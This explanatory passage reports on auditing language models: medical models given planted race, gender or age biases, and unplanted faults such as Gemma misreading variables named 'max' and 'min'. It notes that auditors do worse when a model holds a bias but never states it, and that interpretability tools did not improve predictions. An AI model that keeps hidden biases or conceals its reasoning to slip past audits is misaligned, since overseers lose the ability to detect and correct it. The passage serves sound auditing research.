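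Behavioural tests may work partly because models reveal their faults in writing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. An AI auditor that used only behavioural tools was more successful with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). An auditor that depends on such statements may do badly with a model that has the same bias but never mentions it.

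### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that arise without anyone planting them. In one case, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when asked to explain some code. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which shows that the names caused most of the errors.

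The experimenters then tested whether tools that read the network's internal activity could help to predict the results of such changes. An AI predictor received a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to affect the behaviour substantially. It could also use one of three such tools, including sparse autoencoders. None of them improved its predictions for either of the two models in the main tests, and the result was the same with predictors from three companies.

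The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool describes internal activity in ordinary language, and its descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. As with saliency maps, the user had to guess how the highlighted feature affected the model.

The experimenters did not let the predictor change the prompt or the network's activity, because those changes could have revealed the answer directly. A developer is free to change both. A complete investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 changes to the prompt, cost only one or two dollars.
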